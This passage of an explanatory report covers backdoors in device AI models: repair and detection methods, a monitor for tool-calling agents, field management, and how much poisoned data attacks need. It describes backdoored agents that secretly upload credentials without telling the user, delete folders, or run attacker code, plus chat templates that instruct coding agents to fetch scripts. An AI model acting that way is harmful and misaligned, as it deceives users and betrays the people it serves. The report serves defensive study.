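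The other two methods come from a team at SRI International. Both leave the model unchanged and add a second network that runs beside it. This network compares the signals inside the model for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, then either rejects the picture or adjusts the signals. Reese and colleagues report the correcting version's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and either figure is impressive. But the team trained the second network on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and a camera company is unlikely to have such a collection. In a separate test, switching to reference pictures from a different domain raised attack success from 18% to 29%.

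Other TrojAI teams worked on repairs that need less preparation. Selective Amnesia retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both its proper task and the backdoor, then restores the task using a small set of correct labels. MergeGuard merges neighboring layers to remove neurons associated with the backdoor. It also shrinks some models by up to 15%, which would be useful on a small device.

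Reese and colleagues nevertheless call complete removal an unsolved problem. A repair probably makes the model safer, but none of the methods can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

### Other triggers can survive the repair

Suppose trigger inversion has recovered a yellow patch from the vehicle classifier. The obvious repair is to add the patch to pictures of trucks, label them "truck", and fine-tune the model on them. The company would then retest the patch and find that it no longer works.

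Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this test can be misleading. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before choosing a class. Poisoned training links a region of this feature space to the attacker's class. The original trigger moves pictures into that region, but other changes might too.

To find such changes, they first measured the direction in which the known trigger moves the features. If $\mu_{\text{trigger}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of pictures with and without the trigger, the direction is

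$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

A program then slightly adjusted each picture's pixels to raise the score of the attacker's class and move the features along $d$.

They tried this on models they had repaired with NAD or with BAN, a method that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons. The models sorted pictures into ten classes, so an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time by chance. After repair with BAN, the known trigger worked 9% to 21% of the time, depending on the original attack, while the new triggers worked 74% to 87%. After NAD, the figures were 8% to 10% for the known trigger and 63% to 85% for the new ones.

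These results are a good reason not to judge a repair by the known trigger alone, but they don't establish how much of the original backdoor remained. Small, carefully calculated changes can fool clean models too, and Abad and colleagues do not report how often their search succeeds on a model that never had a backdoor, so some of the 63% to 87% could be ordinary weakness. The program also used the model's weights to calculate a separate change for every picture, which a truck driver can't do with a printed sticker. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single replacement trigger that works on many pictures to future work.

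### Checking each input as it arrives

A device can also look for signs of a trigger while it is running. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a source-agnostic trigger overrides everything else in the picture. If a camera blends a photograph of an ordinary truck with photographs of other vehicles, the classifier's answers should vary, but if the truck has the yellow sticker, they may all be "van".

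The device makes $N$ blended copies of each input and runs the model on all of them. It then measures how varied the answers are, using their average entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Here $p_{n,c}$ is the probability the model gives class $c$ for copy $n$. The entropy $H$ is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one class for every copy, and higher when it spreads the probability across classes. The device flags an input if $H$ is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the company needs only clean pictures and a limit on how many of them the device may flag by mistake.

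Gao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to read any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. They blended an 8 with other digits, and the classifier gave a range of answers. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, it always answered 7. Across three image datasets, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of inputs with a trigger when they set it to flag 1% of clean inputs.

STRIP is designed for triggers that work on any input. If a backdoor affects only trucks, blending in a sedan may hide the features that make the vehicle look like a truck. The model's answers would then vary as usual, and the check would miss the sticker. An attacker who trains the model can also prepare for STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to make the entropy of the answers nearly the same with and without the trigger.

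The main obstacle on a small device is time. With 100 blended copies, the device runs the model 101 times per picture. The board used in the VECODI experiments needed 1.16 seconds to classify one image, so a full check would take almost two minutes. A graphics processor can work on many copies at once, but a tiny processor has to do most of the work in sequence. The device also has to store the pictures it blends in. A hundred color pictures of 96 by 96 pixels take up about 2.8 megabytes, more than ten times that board's working memory.

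Checking only some inputs makes this more affordable. If the device checks a share $q$ of its inputs, the average number of model runs per input is

$$1+qN$$

Checking a random 1% of vehicles with 100 copies each doubles the average workload. The toll operator could do better by checking only vehicles classified as vans, since the fraud depends on that classification. If one vehicle in ten is a van, the average is 11 runs per vehicle. This would also reduce false alarms. With 10,000 vehicles a day and a 1% false alarm rate, checking only vans would flag about ten innocent vehicles a day, compared with about 100 for checking every vehicle.

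A team at Boston University used a check in TrojAI that takes six runs of the model instead of 101. It runs the model once normally and five times with some neurons randomly switched off, on the assumption that the model's confidence changes less when a trigger is present. Reese and colleagues give no separate results for this check.

The table lists the estimated time for each check, including two that the next part describes. The faster chip is hypothetical, and all the estimates exclude the time spent blending pictures or comparing answers.

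| Check | Model runs per input | VECODI board | Chip that needs 20 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 s | 20 ms |
| STRIP, 100 copies, every input | 101 | 117 s | 2.0 s |
| STRIP, 100 copies, 1% of inputs | 2 on average | 2.3 s on average | 40 ms on average |
| Five runs with neurons switched off | 6 | 7.0 s | 120 ms |
| Second model of the same size | 2 | 2.3 s | 40 ms |
| Simple second sensor or fixed rule | 1 | 1.2 s | 20 ms |

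### Second opinions and fixed rules

Comparing the model's output with that of a second model from another vendor takes one extra run and doesn't require a theory of how triggers work. If an attacker has poisoned only one of the models, the sticker should make them disagree. The models need different training pictures and different base models, or one poisoned source could affect both. A bill of materials can help the device maker check this. Oesch and colleagues caution that models with different weights don't necessarily have different weaknesses, because inputs designed to fool one model often fool others too.

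Disagreements would also be common without an attack. Two classifiers that are each right 88% of the time and make mistakes independently will disagree on about one vehicle in five. A toll operator can't have a person review that many pictures, so it would need a cheaper way to settle most of the disagreements.

A different type of sensor may be more useful. A laser scanner beside the road can measure a vehicle's length and height, and a yellow sticker changes neither. The scanner only has to show that something nine meters long is probably not a van. An attacker would then have to fool two devices that work on different principles.

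The company can also put fixed rules outside the model to limit what the product does with an answer. For a number such as a speed, a rule can replace the model's request $m$ with

$$a=\min\big(a_{\max},\,\max(a_{\min},\,m)\big)$$

so that the action $a$ always stays between two limits. For a toll camera, the rule might compare trips. If the same license plate belongs to a truck on Monday and a van on Tuesday, the operator holds the bill until somebody has looked at both pictures. These rules need almost no computing, and engineers can test them completely because they are short and contain nothing learned from data.

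A rule can block a forbidden action more easily than it can make up for something the model missed. Suppose a car's model reads a stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit on a road where the map gives 50. A cap based on the map keeps the car from accelerating to 80, but the car still runs the stop sign. If a backdoor makes the model miss pedestrians wearing a certain T-shirt, no limit on the model's output will reveal them. The car needs another way to detect obstacles, such as radar connected directly to the brakes.

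Rules can check a model's outputs without doing its whole task, so they can help even when a company uses a model precisely because nobody could write rules for that task. For example, a simple rule can flag a vehicle that has apparently changed from a truck to a van overnight, even though recognizing every kind of vehicle is hard. The protection depends on the product and is greatest where the dangerous outputs are few and easy to describe.

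### Monitoring a model that can take actions

Some devices contain a language model that can run commands or call other programs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained such models to behave normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, each time the user asked for something, the model would also upload the user's login credentials to the attacker, without mentioning the upload in its reply.

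To catch this, they built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights first takes about 4 milliseconds to rate the command as safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The monitor doesn't need access to the weights of the model it watches.

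| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a 2-billion-weight judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-weight judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with the 2-billion-weight judge. Its average time is somewhat misleading, because the 42.9% of calls that the classifier sends to the judge take about 1.2 seconds each and the others take almost no time. The judge would also need about 2 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, half as much as the smaller of the two monitored models. That might fit in a car but would not fit in a battery-powered sensor.

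All the malicious calls among the 10,007 tested contained the same upload command, so the 100% shows only that the monitor recognized that command in many different conversations. It might miss a less obvious command, such as a small change to a setting. The 1.73% is reasonably informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands.

A fixed rule might have been enough to stop this attack. If the device can send data only to the company's own servers, an upload to any other address fails whatever the model outputs. A monitor is more useful for devices whose owners expect them to do many different things, because a short list of permitted actions would be too restrictive.

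### Managing devices in the field

After installation, the company needs a way to find bad models and deal with them. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggest occasionally sending each device canary inputs, which are test inputs with known correct answers. The device runs the model once for each canary. A wrong answer could mean somebody has replaced the model or the file is damaged.

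Oesch and colleagues argue that canaries matter most when a backdoor arrives in an official release, because provenance checks will approve the model and only its behavior can reveal the backdoor. But ordinary canaries are also weakest in this case, because every poisoned camera will answer correctly if the pictures contain no yellow stickers. They acknowledge that a finite set of canaries can't rule out an untested trigger, and that a compromised device might recognize the canaries and answer those correctly. Canaries become much more useful once somebody has discovered the trigger, because the company can then send every camera a picture of a truck with a yellow sticker and see which ones answer "van".

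Staged rollout limits how many devices receive a bad update at once. A company with 50,000 cameras might install a new model on 500, wait two weeks, and compare their results with those of nearby cameras running the old one. This should expose a model that misses every truck. It might also expose a backdoor triggered by rain, if it rains during the trial. It won't expose the yellow-sticker backdoor unless a truck with a sticker passes one of the 500 cameras. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait until the full release to use a sticker.

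If the company finds a problem, it can revoke the device's credentials, which cuts the device off from keys and future updates. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, so that an attacker who takes over one camera can't sign updates for the rest. But revocation doesn't repair anything. An offline camera won't receive the message and will keep using the poisoned model, so the company has to decide in advance what a device may do when nobody can check it.

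Disconnecting a device can itself cause harm. Oesch and colleagues warn that a false alarm that grounds a working drone or stops a heart monitor may do as much damage as a real attack. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alarm could use it to shut a device down at a critical moment.

A simple calculation shows why the right policy differs between products. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged device really is compromised, $C$ the harm from leaving a compromised device running, and $Q$ the harm from switching off a healthy one. Switching off is the better choice on average if $pC>(1-p)Q$, or

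$$p>\frac{Q}{C+Q}$$

Suppose a round of canaries wrongly flags 0.1% of 50,000 healthy devices and correctly flags ten compromised ones. About 60 devices are flagged, ten of them correctly, so $p$ is about 17%. For a toll camera, $Q$ is a few hours of lost tolls, so switching off all 60 may be sensible. For a heart monitor, $Q$ could be as large as $C$, in which case the company would need to be more than 50% sure that a device is compromised before switching it off.

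The company can limit what a flagged device does instead of switching it off. A heart monitor, for example, could stop using the model to classify rhythms but still sound an alarm whenever the heart rate goes above or below fixed limits. The patient would lose rhythm classification until a technician had checked the monitor. This is possible only if the engineers built the simpler alarm to work without the model.

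## Fourth view: other attacks deserve attention first

Scanning models, checking records and building safeguards all take money and engineers' time. Supporters of the fourth view accept that someone could plant a backdoor in a vendor's model, but they think most device makers should deal with other attacks first, because an attacker can usually gain as much from those with less effort.

To plant the yellow-sticker backdoor, an attacker has to find out which vendor will supply the camera's model, get mislabeled pictures of trucks into that vendor's training data, and wait months for the new model to reach cameras on the road. The vendor might notice the wrong labels, or the camera company might switch vendors. An attacker who guesses the camera's administrator password could change its reports within hours.

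In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. An attacker who broke into an update server could gain even more, because they could install any software on every camera at once unless the cameras check signatures.

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some formats store a model's weights together with instructions for rebuilding the model, and the loading program carries out those instructions. An engineer could infect a computer that holds the company's passwords and signing keys just by opening such a file.

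The attacker can also look for an input that fools an unpoisoned model, without touching the company's systems. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses by learning wrong shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers could potentially exploit these "natural trojans" as they would planted ones. Anyone who buys the same camera can test patterns on it at home, and a truck driver needs only one that works, although a planted trigger is probably more reliable.

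### How often outsiders can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares published attacks with how companies actually use AI. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered its anonymous questionnaire, 70 of them only partly. About half had models in production, 15.5% worked in healthcare, and 9.2% worked for car makers or their suppliers.

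Of the participants, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% said they used none, so a poisoned base model could affect many users.

However, outsiders seldom had direct access to the training data, which was closed to them in 71.6% of participants' projects and public in 6.6%. An attacker who uses a trigger must also present it to the finished model, and only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders both kinds of access. About seven times as many, 34.6%, gave outsiders enough access to attack with crafted inputs without knowing the weights.

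Grosse and colleagues also used the research survey by Cinà and colleagues to check how much training data published attacks alter. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30% of the data, and the other 12 altered less than 10%. Of 16 papers on poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, 13 altered 10% to 30% and three altered more. Grosse and colleagues then asked participants how much of their training data came from public sources, as a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter in practice. About 30% used no public data, and 20% got less than 10% of their data from public sources. Only about 11% got 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, the range researchers had studied most.

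This is good evidence that many experiments give the attacker too much power, but weaker evidence that backdoors are impractical, because an attack tested with 10% of the data poisoned may work with far less. The 4.7% also excludes dishonest vendors, labeling contractors and insiders, who don't need outsiders' access, and pictures that somebody tampered with before the company collected them. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 10% had still taken more than three quarters of it from public sources.

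A roadside camera differs from most systems in the survey. Nearly half of the participants said outsiders could not send inputs to their model, whereas anyone can give a roadside camera an input by driving past it. More than half worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, fewer than the pixels in a 32-by-32 grayscale image. The participants were mostly in Europe and North America, they reported on their own security, and their answers are three years old. Grosse and colleagues themselves conclude that backdoor attacks are relevant in practice and need defenses.

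### What attackers have done

The documented attacks mostly support the sceptics. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total.

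ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how they worked. In two of them, the attacker had put a Windows remote-control program after the last of the weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. On November 26, the attacker updated the chat template, a small script that formats each request. From then on, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program. The templates of the other three instructed coding agents (language models that can run commands) to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

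The phrase "What is" resembles a trigger, but the attacker wrote it into the template and didn't need to poison any training data. The number of victims is uncertain. Copies of the first two models downloaded before November 26 contained the program but no command to start it. A Windows program would not run on most cameras, though it could infect the computer of an engineer testing models for a camera.

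Criminals who break into AI systems also have simpler uses for them than planting backdoors. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI systems exposed to the internet, including a type of gateway that passes requests to language models. The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, much as they might on any other server.

Insiders could poison a model more easily, but the cases that Reese and colleagues list are mostly accusations of theft, including from Tesla, Google and Yahoo. The exception is an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. If the allegation is true, an insider damaged a model, but Reese and colleagues don't mention a hidden trigger.

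### What researchers have demonstrated

Microsoft published several pieces of research on backdoors in November 2026, all about language models that can run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could make coding agents run an attacker's code. This research examines a possible attack rather than an actual incident.

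*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed demonstration, involved three of the same researchers. The team played the part of a dishonest publisher who fine-tunes an open model and offers it for download. They used two models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, that were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. When a trigger appeared in a file or a program's output, the model would delete the user's working folder, leak the user's commands or open a connection for the attacker. The researchers ran the attacks in isolated test environments and did not release the models.

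The attack worked up to 96.2% of the time on code projects that were not in the training data, but it needed a lot of poison. With one poisoned session for every ten clean ones, it never worked outside the training tasks, and the best results required one for every two. The poisoned sessions also had to include reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, success outside the training tasks fell to 1% or less. A dishonest vendor could meet these requirements, but a labeling contractor could hardly do so.

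The vendor could also hide the damage to the model's ordinary performance. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on one set of programming tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but brief further training raised it to 35.6%, and the backdoor still worked. The larger model recovered less. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues made the backdoor work only if the program running the model offered a particular tool. The larger model then carried out the attack in 95% of trials with that tool and in none without it. A device maker that tested such a model outside its finished product could miss the backdoor even if it knew the trigger.

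A separate Microsoft demonstration, Lazarus, plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely used neurons in a finished model instead of poisoning its training data, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). When the trigger appears, each edited neuron forces the model to output one piece of a command. With seven neurons edited, one model output a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger. On two larger models, the rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%. These figures measure how often the model outputs the command, not how often a complete attack succeeds. Microsoft has not seen an attacker use the technique.

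Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, points out that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout a model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so subtracting the base model's weights should make the edits stand out.

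Editing weights is also becoming cheap. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked AI agents to plant backdoors in five open models that read images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30 and required no training. The models had between 500 million and 4 billion weights, so the smaller ones might fit on the hardware in a car or a phone.

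An attacker might also change the weights after a device has loaded them. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the security firm Eclypsium on the firmware, drivers and other software beneath a model. Tampering with any of these could alter how the model behaves, even if the stored file had a valid signature. The report describes possible attacks, not an actual incident. A sceptic might add that someone who controls a camera's operating system can replace "truck" with "van" in the output, and that altering the weights would mainly make the fraud harder to trace.

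### Poisoned weights in real use

No one has publicly documented a backdoor in the learned weights of a vendor's model inside a device. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI researchers had also run their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

The threat that most concerns a device maker is a dormant backdoor planted in a model before the maker buys it, and all the evidence for that threat still comes from laboratories. None of the real poisoning cases, such as Gmail's spam filter, involved a backdoor of this kind.

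### Why the lack of incidents is weak evidence

Reese and colleagues warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety. A break-in through a password may leave a login record, and malware leaves a file that a scanner can find. But when a well-made backdoor causes a camera to classify a truck as a van, the error looks like any of the camera's ordinary mistakes. Nobody would record an incident unless they noticed a pattern in the mistakes.

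The value of inspecting models depends on how well the scanner detects backdoors. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 models with a scanner that catches half of all backdoors, and find none. If one model in 500 had a backdoor, the sample would contain about six backdoored models, and the scanner would catch three on average. The inspectors would have about a 5% chance of finding none, so they could reasonably rule out a rate much above one in 500, but not a rate of one in 5,000. If the scanner can't detect the kind of backdoor attackers use, finding none is no evidence that such backdoors are rare.

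A backdoor can also reach more products than a stolen password. An attacker who breaks into one camera company's update server gets only that company's cameras, while one who poisons a popular base model might reach products from dozens of companies. Banerjee makes a related point in a fictional scenario set in 2028, when AI writes nearly all new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers, tired of breaking into systems one at a time, see an opportunity in this dependence. The scenario illustrates why a government might accept costs that would put off a toll cheat.

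Poisoning also suits a patient attacker, because cameras, cars and medical monitors can stay in use for ten years or more and the trigger needs to work only when it matters. A company has no reason to replace a model that seems to be working, whereas it can change a weak password everywhere once it learns of the problem.

### Which device makers should worry

Grosse and colleagues note that companies adopt a defense only if it costs less than the harm they expect it to prevent. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack during the product's life, $L$ the loss it would cause, $r$ the share of the risk that the defense removes, and $D$ its cost. The defense is worth buying if

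$$r\,p\,L>D$$

The figures in this table are invented:

| Product and defense | Chance of attack, $p$ | Loss, $L$ | Risk removed, $r$ | Expected saving, $rpL$ | Cost, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll camera, unique passwords | 10% | $2 million | 90% | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Toll camera, backdoor scan | 0.1% | $2 million | 50% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Car, backdoor scan | 0.1% | $200 million | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

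The toll-camera company should fix its passwords and skip the scan. Nobody knows the real chance of a backdoor, but it would have to be above 5%, fifty times the assumed figure, for the scan to save more than it costs. The sceptics' argument applies to companies like this one, which face modest losses, have devices connected to the internet, and keep other records that would eventually reveal a fraud. The argument is stronger if the company still ships every camera with the same password.

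The car maker's decision is much less certain. Its scan pays for itself if the chance of a backdoor is above 0.05%, and no existing evidence can establish whether it is. Makers of medical monitors and military drones are in a similar position, as are companies that put one base model into many products. They can't neglect passwords and updates either, but they have more reason to pay for scans as well.

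The sceptics' argument is also weaker for devices that never connect to a network. A sensor with no remote login and no online updates gives an attacker fewer easy ways to attack it, so the vendor's model makes up a larger share of the risk. If that model has a backdoor, the device maker may have to recall every sensor to replace the model.

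## How much poisoned data is enough?

It matters to all four views whether a labeling contractor has to mislabel 50 trucks or 5,000 to plant the yellow-sticker backdoor. If a backdoor requires poisoning a large share of the training data, few outsiders could plant one, as the sceptics argue, and a vendor could catch it by checking a modest sample of the pictures. If a small fixed number of examples is enough, a sample will often miss them, and the device maker has more reason to test the finished model or limit what it can do.

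The poison count $N$ is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is $N/n$, where $n$ is the size of the whole training set. An attack that needs a fixed share gets harder as the vendor collects more data, because the attacker must poison more examples. One percent of 60,000 pictures is 600, but one percent of 10 million is 100,000. If an attack needs only a fixed count, collecting more data does not make it harder.

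### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Most experiments vary the share of poisoned data within one dataset, which can't separate the two explanations. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated them by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

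Each poisoned document started with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. This is a fairly harmless payload, but the researchers could measure it without first training the model to be an assistant. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

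The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger was present, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. But the number needed depended on how the model was trained. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 16-fold cut it from 90 to 20. The number is therefore "near-constant" in the sense that adding clean data barely changes it, but it won't be 250 for every model.

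### Whether the backdoor survives further training

A vendor normally trains a raw language model further before selling it. Souly and colleagues simulated this for the German backdoor with examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 of these cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a larger set cut the rate on another model to almost zero. But these examples directly countered what the attacker had taught the model, and a vendor who didn't know about the backdoor might not have any like them.

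In a more realistic test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a particular company's name. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

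The attack still worked occasionally when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So a backdoor planted with that much poison can survive clean training, but the strong results required 200 times as much. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the training set grows.

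### SilentCall's 161 training runs

SilentCall's backdoor uploads login credentials when triggered by the date, which is more harmful than producing gibberish. To build it, Pallakonda and colleagues used a language model to write more than 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. They turned each conversation into a clean example with an earlier date and a poisoned copy dated 2026, with one upload command added. The assistant's written replies were identical in both, so the model learned not to mention the upload, although no part of the training specifically rewarded secrecy.

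They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times, each time with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Runs commonly installed it from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of data that was poisoned was a poor predictor. With a share of 25% to 35%, 22 of 48 runs installed the backdoor, but only 6 of 17 did with a share of 35% to 45%.

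The attack's success also depended on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training errors were almost identical, so a vendor watching the training process could not have told which models were backdoored.

The threshold is much higher than the 50 to 90 examples in the German experiment. This may be because a hidden upload is harder to learn than a change of language, but the two experiments also used different models and training settings. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one model size, payload and trigger in these runs, so 750, like 250, is not a universal threshold.

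### Clean data keeps the fault hidden

Pallakonda and colleagues counted an installed backdoor as tied to its trigger if the model made the upload on at most 2% of ordinary requests. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Tied to the trigger | Ordinary requests that caused an upload (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
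| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The backdoor depended on its trigger in 31 of the 36 runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 runs where they did.

This comparison may overstate the importance of the ratio. Of the 36 runs, 23 used the largest clean set, which the poisoned examples could never outnumber. Without those runs, the figures are 8 of 13 against 7 of 27. The gap remains, but the absolute number of clean examples might matter as much as the ratio.

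Either way, the clean examples teach the model when not to make the upload. If there are too few of them, "always upload" fits the training data almost as well as "upload from 2026". In the traffic camera's data, ordinary trucks labeled "truck" similarly keep the model from learning to label all trucks as vans, an error the vendor would soon find in testing.

In partial poisoning, the attacker supplies a few hundred or a thousand bad examples and relies on the vendor's good data to keep the fault narrow. A vendor that responds to the threat by collecting more clean pictures of the same kind may only make the backdoor harder to notice.

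An attacker is more likely to run short of clean examples in a rare class. Even a minority of poisoned examples can cause a broad fault. In Dahme's sound classifier, mislabeling about a quarter of the truck clips made the model miss nearly all trucks.

### When one example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some models. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by whether the total $f^\top x$ is negative.

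The attacker picks a random direction $u$ and adds one example, $x_p=r\,u$, with the label of the class they want. If inputs contain many numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the clean examples, so the clean data have little influence on the weights in that direction. A large enough poisoned example can then determine them. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $x_p$ to any input:

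$$f^\top(x+\alpha x_p)=f^\top x+\alpha\,f^\top x_p$$

Training has made $f^\top x_p$ positive, so a large enough $\alpha$ outweighs whatever the model would otherwise have answered.

The proof guarantees success, with high probability, if the size $r$ of the poisoned example satisfies

$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

$n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is an upper limit on the size of a clean example, and $C$ is a training setting. $\tau$ is an upper limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The right-hand side is always more than $n\tau R$, so with 10,000 examples and $\tau=0.01$, the poisoned example would have to be more than 100 times $R$. A larger dataset still needs only one poisoned example, but that example must be larger to guarantee success.

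The attack is much easier if the clean data have no component in some direction, as when one pixel is black in every picture. The required size is then only $1/\sqrt{C}$, and the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one, so no test on such inputs could distinguish them.

The attacker doesn't need to see any clean examples but must know the model's design, the training method and settings, the number of training examples, and limits on input and output sizes. For neural networks, the proof covers only simple networks with very wide layers and no bias terms (constants that most networks add at each layer). It also assumes that training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, and that the attacker knows how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example.

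In experiments, one poisoned example was enough to backdoor classifiers for spam, phishing sites, forest types, digits and small photographs, and that example could be much smaller than the proof requires. For the photographs, the poisoned example was no larger than the clean ones, but the change that triggers the backdoor at run time was about four times the size of the largest clean picture. A printed sticker could not produce that change, because it affects the whole image and a camera's pixels have a maximum brightness. For spam, both the poisoned example and the change were within the normal range. A sensor that reports a short list of numbers may therefore be more exposed than a camera. Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether a filter would detect the poisoned example.

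### Small models of the kind devices run

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier small enough for cheap hardware on 8,000 small pictures of digits or clothes. One of them, logistic regression, had fewer than 8,000 weights. They added a white square of three by three pixels to some of the pictures. With 400 poisoned pictures (5%), the attack worked 96.7% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. They didn't test a lower share, so fewer might be enough.

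Other image experiments suggest that less can be enough, though the results vary:

- In *CIS-BA*, where the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, attack success on an object detector leveled off once the poison share passed 0.9%.
- *RPP* (2026) reports success above 95% with a share of 0.3%, but in a dataset whose classes were extremely unequal in size.
- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures all failed completely at 0.1%.
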